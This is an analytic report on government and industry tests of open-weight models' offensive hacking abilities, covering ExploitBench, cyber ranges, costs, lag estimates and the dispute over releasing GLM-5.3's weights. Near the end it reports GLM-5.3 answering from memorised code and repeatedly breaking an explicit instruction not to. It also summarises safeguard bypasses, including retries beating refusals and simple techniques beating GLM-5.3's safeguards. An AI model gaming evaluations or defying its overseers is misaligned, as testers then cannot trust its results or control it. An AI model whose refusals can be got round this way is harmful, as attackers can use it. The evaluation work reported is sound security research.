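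The likely reason is that an ExploitBench task doesn't say what the exploit is for. Security teams also build exploits, to find out which repairs are urgent, and GLM-5.2's refusals appear to depend on the user stating bad intentions, which an attacker has no reason to do. SaferAI, a nonprofit, got a similar result in its own tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI treats its own figures as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model, since a self-hosted copy need not keep its refusals.

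### How UK AISI measures the lag

UK AISI measures the lag in months more directly. It finds the leading closed model that did about as well on the same hacking tasks and compares the two models' release dates. The 70 short tasks ranged from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones for a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt.

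On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute also ran both models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an entire attack. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. The lag of four to seven months comes from these comparisons. In the same kind of testing, the lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

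Both models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched. AISI worked out the costs from the developers' advertised prices, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Closed model compared | Cost per solved task | Cost of a range run of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $6.12 against $15.17 | $46 against $85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | $0.28 against $12.50 | $1.19 against $85 |

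An attacker could run V4 Pro on a range about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. This is a real advantage on short tasks, where a second or third attempt often works. It helps less on a long attack if the model gets stuck at the same step each time, and V4 Pro fell behind even Anthropic's older and smaller Sonnet 4.5 on the ranges. The dollar figures are approximate because the institute ran the open-weight models through other providers.

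A third group of testers reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, which also hosted the model itself, put GLM-5.2's hacking ability in the range of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with lower reliability. Some earlier tests were more favorable. A week after the model's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security firms Semgrep and Graphistry had found it on a par with the leading American models. But those firms tested how well models investigate incidents and discover flaws, not how well they write exploits.

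### Did the tests draw out the model's full ability?

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, and small differences in it can change results considerably. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI added a prompt from Z.ai that only specifies the answer's format. Lee and Brumley tried sending models reminders during a run, for instance to submit unfinished work for grading. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. CAISI turned the reminders on for every model, so all the models were tested under the same conditions, but those conditions favoured some more than others.

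UK AISI says it did no special tuning for the open-weight models and its results probably understate their abilities slightly. An attacker who depends on one model has good reason to do that tuning, so the lag in practice may be shorter than four months.

A model's measured hacking ability also depends on its computing budget. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens per attempt to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by how long tasks take a skilled person. One recent leading model could reliably do tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about four hours with 50 million.

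GLM-5.2's scores at 2.5 million tokens therefore probably understate what a patient attacker could do with it. But the small budget is a poor reason to doubt the four-month lag, because it limits the closed models too. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

CAISI's token budgets are hard to compare with these. For CTF-Archive, CAISI allowed a million "weighted" tokens, counting everything the model writes in full, new material it reads at 23%, and all reading, including repeats, at 2%. An agent rereads its own history at nearly every step, but ten million tokens of rereading use only a fifth of the allowance. CAISI's budget is therefore larger than it looks next to the British 2.5 million, which counts every token.

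### Refusals left in place

CAISI removed the outer filters from the American models but left the trained-in refusals in every model, including GLM-5.2. A serious attacker would remove those refusals first. CAISI could therefore, in principle, have mistaken refusals for inability and scored GLM-5.2 too low.

The objection has little force for this model, because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the exploit tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. UK AISI found much the same. V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly when it involved taking a finished program apart to see how it works, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. The objection would matter more for a future open-weight model with firmer refusals, and testing a copy without them would be a simple precaution. Neither institute tried extra training on writing exploits, which might raise the model's skill as well as its willingness.

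The lag also needs to be read with the filters in mind, because it compares GLM-5.2 with American models running without them, which ordinary customers can't get. A criminal choosing a tool in July 2026 could use GLM-5.2 or try Opus 4.8, which might block the request and report the account. Mythos Preview wasn't on sale. GLM-5.2 may therefore have been the best model available to that criminal, however far it was behind the frontier.

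### Leaked answers and short tasks

GLM-5.2's results on software show why testers worry about test answers leaking into training data. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2, four points below CAISI's earlier result for Opus 4.6. On the unpublished PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, 18 points below Opus 4.6's 60%. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the two tests involve different work, so leaked answers may not account for all of the difference.

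Both of CAISI's current hacking tests are public, so a model could have been trained on the answers. ExploitBench has some protection because its grader rejects copied addresses, although Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation altogether. CTF-Archive has less because its puzzles come from past competitions. The best evidence that leaked answers didn't seriously inflate CAISI's result is that GLM-5.2 also performed level with Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short tasks, which are private. Otherwise, GLM-5.2 should have matched only an older model on those tasks.

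The shortage of long tasks is a more serious weakness. Only eight of the 70 British tasks are at expert level, and the longest in the whole suite would take a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed on the longest tasks almost every time, according to AISI, so the suite can no longer measure how far ahead the best closed models are. The ranges are longer, but there are few of them, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence. When a model stalls on a range, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the plan.

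The limited evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 falls further behind as tasks get longer. It trailed by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on the ranges. Irregular found that in multi-stage attacks it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to continue. It finished none of these attacks, while the three comparable models did better. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was therefore more useful to someone who already knew how to run an attack and wanted help with the steps than to someone who wanted the model to carry out the whole attack.

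The lag also describes only past progress. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. The institute declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly. A partial answer came in September, when *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported that GLM-5.2's successor could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview.

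## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: attacks on simulated company networks

GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking for only a month. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of it a week later. GLM-5.2 could carry out individual steps of an attack but tended to stall before finishing, so the interesting question was whether K3 could complete a whole attack.

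### What a cyber range adds to single tasks

A single hacking task gives the model one problem and a clear place to start, such as a known flaw that needs an exploit. On a cyber range, the model starts with access to a network and has to work out what to do next. It might find a password in a script on one machine and need it hundreds of commands later to log in to another. AISI describes the skill this takes as sustaining both planning and execution over a long attack.

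A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model finishes a long attack. If a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time and can't retry, it will finish the attack in 19% of its runs. At 98% per step, it will finish in 52%, although the two models would look almost identical on single tasks. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents do retry and some steps are much harder than others.

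The range in the July assessment, UK AISI's "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate zones, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Its builders planted weaknesses that form a chain from the first access to the final goal. Testers record how far a model gets with up to 100 million tokens. Because the steps come in sequence, one hard step can block a model that could have completed all the later ones.

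### Kimi K3 in July

K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If the average covers the same ten attempts, the other nine averaged about step 15.

K3 finished this range in one attempt in ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. No publicly released model of any kind had finished it before April 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Four closed models had done so by the time of the K3 assessment, and the best two finished six and seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

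K3 did worse at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it didn't reach the final step, running its own code on the target (arbitrary code execution), for any of the 41 browser flaws. The best American models reached it for 20 on average. K3 still completed The Last Ones once, which shows that the range doesn't require exploits that difficult. An intruder can get far into a poorly maintained network with stolen passwords and simple flaws.

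Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gave the overall ExploitBench scores as 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the top American models, which the assessment did not name. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation as a possible reason for the gap. The gap is wide partly because K3 was compared with the very best American models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, strong models that had led the field a little earlier, had scored only about 40% in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, not far above K3.

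The assessment was also quick. The two institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, whose weights were not yet public. CAISI's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

Moonshot announced an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company said it had reduced the new model's offensive hacking ability. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that it did this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights in November.

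On 8 December, Britain's AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards switched off, while K3.1 Pro ran through an online service as Moonshot had released it and refused no requests.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the test ranges, "Doing Life", as a simulated small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine has antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and machines sign their network traffic so that an intruder can't easily forge it. The model starts inside the network and has 23 steps to complete. K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and reached step 20 on average, compared with two of ten and step 19 for Mythos 5.

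A harder version, "Doing Life Advanced", starts the model outside the network with no passwords. Its only target at first is a vulnerable website that the builders deliberately exposed. The machines behind the website have security updates installed, and accounts have fewer rights. K3.1 Pro completed this attack once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 got as far as step 21.

Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for the failed runs. If those cost the same, three successes in ten runs work out to $140 per success, and one in ten on the harder version to $420. Both sums are tiny compared with a ransom. Running a private copy is harder, because Moonshot puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per weight, the weights alone take up about three terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many criminals would have to rent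 servers or go through a hosting company, which could in principle notice them.

It is hard to say how much effect Moonshot's cut had, because AISI had no uncut version to compare. The cut may have done little, or the model might have scored higher without it. Breaking into a network also draws heavily on ordinary programming and system administration, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. Exploit writing depends more on specialised material, so the cut may have had more effect there. But AISI didn't test exploit writing in December, so its results don't show whether K3.1 Pro can do any better than K3's zero out of 41.

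### How much ten runs can prove

Three successes against two is very thin evidence for ranking two models. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives these:

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| The Last Ones | Best closed model | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
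| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Claude Mythos 5 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 | 0–24% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

On Doing Life, the intervals for K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 overlap almost completely. If two models each succeeded a quarter of the time, their totals after ten runs would differ about four times in five. So the result is no evidence that K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5, and only weak evidence that they are equal, because the true rates could be 15% for K3.1 Pro and 45% for Mythos 5, or the reverse. AISI warns that 10 to 12 attempts can't rule out modest differences.

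The step counts add a little evidence because they include the failed runs. The averages of 20 and 19 imply that both models' failed attempts usually ended around step 18 or 19. Since the two models also finished about equally often, their capabilities are probably similar.

Small samples are enough to detect large differences. If K3 and the best closed model were equally capable on The Last Ones, a gap at least as wide as one success against seven would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. For a defender, whether a model can complete an attack at all matters more than how it ranks. A 23-step attack is too long to complete by luck, so three successes are enough to show that K3.1 Pro can get through a network like Doing Life, though they give only a rough idea of how often.

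K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI had estimated in July. If K3.1 Pro is somewhat weaker than Mythos 5, the right comparison is an older American model, and the lag is longer. Anyone who needed a private copy had to wait another one to five weeks for the weights.

### Zero Energy

Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. It imitates the office network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on protecting their systems. Reviewers checked the design for security, and nobody deliberately included an attack route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to see whether a model could find a route by itself.

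KBY Technologies reports that two OpenAI models solved the range with their safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that ran to the end. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. They formed theories about possible weaknesses, tested them and wrote their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its ranges before. A configuration mistake helped them by giving them more initial access to the internal network than AISI had planned, though no passwords.

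K3.1 Pro failed all twelve of its attempts on Zero Energy, which suggests that good security still keeps downloadable models out of networks as well built as this one. Few real companies get a full security review of their network's design, so the result is less reassuring for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models behind the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

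### What the ranges leave out

No security team watches any of these networks. An agent loses no points for setting off alarms, and nobody disconnects the machine it is using. Doing Life has antivirus software, which both models worked around, but The Last Ones has none. All the networks belong entirely to the fictional company, with no cloud services, and Zero Energy has no ordinary users either. The builders guaranteed that a way through existed on every network except Zero Energy.

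Most of this means the scores overstate how well the models would do against a bank, where staff watch for intruders and respond at night. The lack of defenders in the simulations matters less for a small council or a clinic, where an alert may go unread all weekend. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes the institute's caution that neither Doing Life range "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network".

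But a range also tests the model against a single target, while a criminal can attack many. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting into each of 20 similar networks, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A low success rate can therefore be enough for a ransomware gang that doesn't care which company it attacks.

### The July headline five months on

The July headline "well behind US rivals" was accurate, and it would still have been accurate in December, when K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy twelve times and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it twelve times. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Chinese models were not yet much of a danger. Companies have to defend against the model an attacker can get, and that model had become more capable even though the gap with US models stayed roughly the same. In July the best downloadable model had completed one attack on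 a network without defensive tools. By December its successor had completed four on networks with antivirus software, one of them starting from outside.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because AISI's December comparison did not include K3 on the new ranges or K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones. The new ranges also have fewer steps, and models had 200 million tokens per attempt instead of 100 million. In July, AISI had declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. At least one open-weight model has still done so on network attacks, and on schedule. An assessment of a foreign-developed model therefore goes out of date within months, which is a better argument for continuous testing than any one of the scores.

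NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results, warns all organisations that their risks have changed. It forecasts that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027. Adding a lag of four to seven months to GPT-6.2 Astra's November release gives a date between March and June. This assumes that the lag holds through another large jump in capability and that Chinese developers keep publishing the weights of their strongest models.

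KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models can already break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. The agency doesn't think they can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. It expects defenders could detect most such attacks, and it wants them to take old systems off the internet and install security fixes on the rest within hours instead of days.

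## GLM-5.3: an exploit-writing model released for anyone to download

Kimi K3's weak point was writing exploits. On 14 August 2026, a month after K3's release, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The company considered the new model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it held back the weights for about two weeks to do safety work. Four outside testers published results over the following months, and two of Z.ai's American competitors argued that such releases were dangerous.

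### From announcement to download

Z.ai deliberately trained the model for security work. The company had it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend its skill at exploiting them to double. If one skill grows out of the other, a developer that trains a model to find bugs may also end up with one that can write exploits.

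Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June and made GLM-5.3 entirely by training that model further, so anyone could have started from the same point that summer. A state agency might be able to repeat the work, but a criminal gang would struggle, because Z.ai needed more practice environments than its own developers could build and used AI agents to produce them. The government tests of GLM-5.2 involved no such extra training, so they couldn't show what the model might do after it.

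In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that CAISI also uses. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 (78.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%) were still far ahead. Z.ai also reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on another benchmark, CyberGym, less than a point above both American models. This result is less informative, though it produced headlines about a Chinese lead. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post by the Italian technology company noze, CyberGym tests whether a model can make a program fail at a known flaw, not whether it can find a new one. Triggering a known flaw is an early step towards an exploit.

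During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access under a tiered scheme. Accounts differ on what everyone else could use. A Wired story reprinted as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described a limited release to trusted partners, but DeepLearning.AI's article listed the model on Z.ai's ordinary subscriptions. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, considered the delay the first by a Chinese developer on safety grounds.

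Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy. So the two weeks gave Z.ai time to improve the refusals and its partners time to look for flaws in their own products. That is a short head start compared with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public for months while selected defenders used it.

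The delay also seems not to have covered a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai had been offering anonymously as Ox Alpha. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Z.ai confirmed the connection and published Flash's weights before the full model's. Flash has 320 billion parameters to the full model's 753 billion, so it is easier to run. Anthropic later got Flash to build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA (2026), which published an AI-written French summary of a report in The Decoder. If that is accurate, Flash was already a capable exploit writer when Z.ai released its weights.

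Z.ai released the full weights around the end of August. In a follow-up post on the licence, noze concluded that its special conditions would barely affect an ordinary Italian company, and noted that people had already made compressed copies of the model that a laboratory could run on its own hardware.

### Four outside assessments

CAISI published its findings first, on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and estimated that the model trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic followed on 29 September, and the security company Irregular in late October. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published a report on 30 October, described in 日本時事新聞's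 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts per flaw | about 61% | Leading American models of four months earlier |
| Anthropic | Building a working browser exploit | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a separate, similar test |
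| Japan's institute | ExploitBench, one attempt per flaw | 52% | Opus 4.8: 33%; GLM-5.2: 21% |

The exploit-writing results agree closely. Japan's institute came within about two points of Z.ai's own score, so Z.ai had not exaggerated. CAISI's figure is higher partly because it counted the best of three attempts. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview also fits the 57.2% that CAISI gave Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in July, before GLM-5.3 existed. The gap between 50 and 56 successes is too small to rank the two models. If they were equally good and every attempt were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

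In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the highest tier on eight of the 41 flaws. On seven of those it ran code of its own choosing, and on the eighth it controlled which instruction the program would execute next. GLM-5.2 reached that tier on none and Opus 4.8 on one. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each of the seven complete exploits, compared with Google's $10,000 reward for the first one.

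These exploits would not be enough to take over somebody's computer. The institute tested Chrome's V8 component in isolation, but a real browser also runs code from web pages in a separate process with few permissions, and an attacker would need another flaw to escape that process. The exploits also targeted known flaws, so the model's training data may have included published analyses or even working attack code. The institute couldn't tell from its results whether GLM-5.3 had reproduced a solution from that data or worked one out.

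A separate test by Irregular gave direct evidence that GLM-5.3 draws on memory. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs, asked the model to find them, and then reviewed transcripts with the help of an AI agent. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Presumably a model that remembers the original program can compare the two versions and notice what has changed. This would help much less in a real search, where the flaw is in the original. Scores on planted flaws may therefore overstate how well a model finds unknown ones. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem doesn't obviously favour GLM-5.3 in a comparison with them.

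Irregular then explicitly forbade the model to write out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what an agent built on GLM-5.3 can access. It matters less to an attacker, who mostly wants to reach the goal and has fewer rules to enforce, though an agent that ignores an instruction to avoid drawing attention might get the attacker caught.

The testers differ most on how far GLM-5.3 trails. CAISI's estimate of four months matches the time between Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in August. The research group Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months on an index of hacking ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Irregular's results suggest a longer lag, since it first saw this kind of progress on whole attacks in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 also trailed further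 on whole attacks than on single tasks, so some of the disagreement probably reflects what each group measured.

GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none two months earlier. GLM-5.3 used an initial foothold to reach internal services, found other routes through the network, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its scripts when they broke. But "at least once" could mean one success in many attempts, and the model failed the other ten scenarios every time.

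### How a test set-up nearly hid the model's ability

Japan's institute almost reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, below the 2.80 that GLM-5.2 had scored. It earned points on only nine flaws, compared with 37 for the older model.

The logs showed that GLM-5.3 never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so it didn't submit any exploit it may have built for them. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its turns, which suggested a fault in the harness, the program that passes tasks and results to the model. If the harness drops the model's earlier reasoning between steps, the model has to continue without it.

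The institute changed the harness to keep the reasoning it received, send earlier reasoning back to the model and explicitly switch on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's calls to the grader rose from 19 to 181, and its average score rose to 8.34 points. GLM-5.2 also improved, to 3.37. Because the institute made all three changes at once, it can't say which one mattered. It compared these results with the 5.22 points it had published for Opus 4.8 before the changes, so the comparison may slightly overstate GLM-5.3's lead.

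A faulty harness made the strongest open-weight model at hacking look almost harmless. That is a much bigger error than the ones testers usually worry about, such as losing a few points to poor elicitation, which might shift a lag estimate by a month. The institute could check its results against the much higher scores Z.ai and CAISI had already published, and against other groups' reports that GLM-5.3 was good at attacks. Testers of a new model may not have such evidence, and a tester working alone without it would have to catch the fault from the logs.

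On 2 October the institute reported that advanced exploit writing had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It based that finding on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had already been available for about a month. The institute revised its assessment within four weeks, which is quick for a government report, but a company that read only the first report would have underestimated what attackers could download.

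The institute suggests using such results to decide which security fixes to install first. A company would take a flaw that a new model can now exploit, confirm from the logs which weakness the model actually used, and check whether its own systems expose the affected software to outsiders. Existing priority lists are based on factors such as severity and known attacks, and none records what a particular AI model can do. The institute hasn't tested whether its method would improve companies' priorities. It also warns against postponing a fix because a model failed to exploit the flaw, since an attacker can give the same model better tools and more information.

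### Anthropic's assessment of a competitor

Anthropic sells access to its models, while Z.ai gives away GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic therefore benefits if customers and governments see free Chinese models as dangerous, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. There is plenty of it for the capability results. CAISI and Japan's institute, neither of which has a competing product, both found a large jump.

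Anthropic's findings on safeguards should be read with more caution. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. Similarly, the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Nobody else appears to have repeated that comparison with Claude, and Anthropic was better placed than anyone to block the techniques it tried. CAISI's hijacking tests on an older Claude model showed that attacks written for a particular model can do far better than general ones. So the result shows that Claude resists methods that easily defeat GLM-5.3, but not how well it would resist attacks written for it.

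As with DeepSeek's models, the bypass rates matter mainly for casual misuse. A serious attacker can keep trying bypasses on a private copy, or use one of the unlocked versions that, according to Le Fil IA's summary, are already circulating.

### The flaws Z.ai found

Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 mainly as a tool for defence. With the announcement, it published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that over 1,000 of them were of medium or high risk and that some were in Android, Windows and macOS. Antipov (2026), in *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5*, puts the number of critical vulnerabilities at 107. The oldest dates from 1981, and the average age is 26.6 years. That average is surprisingly high for a list that includes Android, which first shipped on a phone in 2008, so it may cover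 only some of the flaws.

The total is plausible, but it doesn't measure what GLM-5.3 can do alone. Antipov credits models of the GLM family, not just the new one, and researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, also took part. Human checking can greatly reduce such counts. As noze points out, AI agents in the paper that introduced CyberGym produced 759 crashes, from which manual review confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. If Z.ai's 2,436 were raw crashes, the same ratio would leave about 29 vulnerabilities. Z.ai describes them as verified, so the real figure is presumably much higher, but the best evidence would be how many the projects' maintainers have accepted and fixed.

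Finding flaws also helps only the people who install the fixes. GLM-5.3 is much better than its predecessor at turning a published fix into an attack on the old version, so each fix from Z.ai's search also helps attackers target machines that haven't been updated yet.

Z.ai also argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have tools as good as the ones Anthropic reserves for its partners. The need seems real. Anthropic's partners have used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but plenty of important software belongs to people who would never have been made partners. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 also cost less than Opus 4.8, averaging $3.70 to reach a flaw for the first time, compared with $7.26, even though it used more tokens.

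Publishing the weights is only one way to meet that need. Z.ai also offers OpenVuln, a hosted service that scans code for vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3. This could give a volunteer most of the benefit while Z.ai kept control of the model. It wouldn't suit an organisation that can't send its code to Beijing, or one in Hugging Face's position in July, when closed models refused to analyse the attack and it used an earlier GLM in-house instead. Those uses do require a downloadable model, but they are narrower than Z.ai's case for releasing one.

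### The dispute over publishing the weights

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI, too, competes with Z.ai, and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but neither fact makes his prediction wrong. When he made it, the evidence was mostly Z.ai's own scores, which the later tests confirmed.

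Those tests can't show how many more attacks would follow. That depends largely on whether a shortage of exploits was holding criminals back. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued before GLM-5.3's release that no single task holds the criminal economy back. In his view, the change comes from private agents that can help with many tasks, so that one person could supervise a team of them through each stage of a break-in. If he is right, exploit writing matters less than the ability to work steadily through a whole attack, at which GLM-5.3 was weaker. Kimi K3 had completed an attack on a simulated company network in July, even though it could not write a complete browser exploit.

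Anthropic doesn't deny that models like GLM-5.3 help defenders. It had expected the ability to spread, and held Mythos Preview back so that trusted organisations could find and repair flaws first. It objects that Z.ai released a model with similar abilities "without meaningful safeguards". But it is hard to say what safeguards would be meaningful in a model that anyone can alter. A developer could remove hacking data from training, as Moonshot said it did for K3.1 Pro, but that model still completed attacks on simulated networks. Meeting Anthropic's standard would probably mean keeping the weights of the strongest hacking models private, or at least waiting much longer than two weeks to release them.

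Waiting longer would have some value even if the ability eventually spreads. Each month gives defenders time to repair flaws, and the Japanese results suggest that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws that its predecessor couldn't. The benefit shrinks if another developer publishes an equally good model in the meantime. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought that point had already come in June. He read a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that nobody could still keep such abilities from malicious users. He was right about GLM-5.2's level of skill but about two months early on complete browser exploits, which no open-weight model tested by then had managed.

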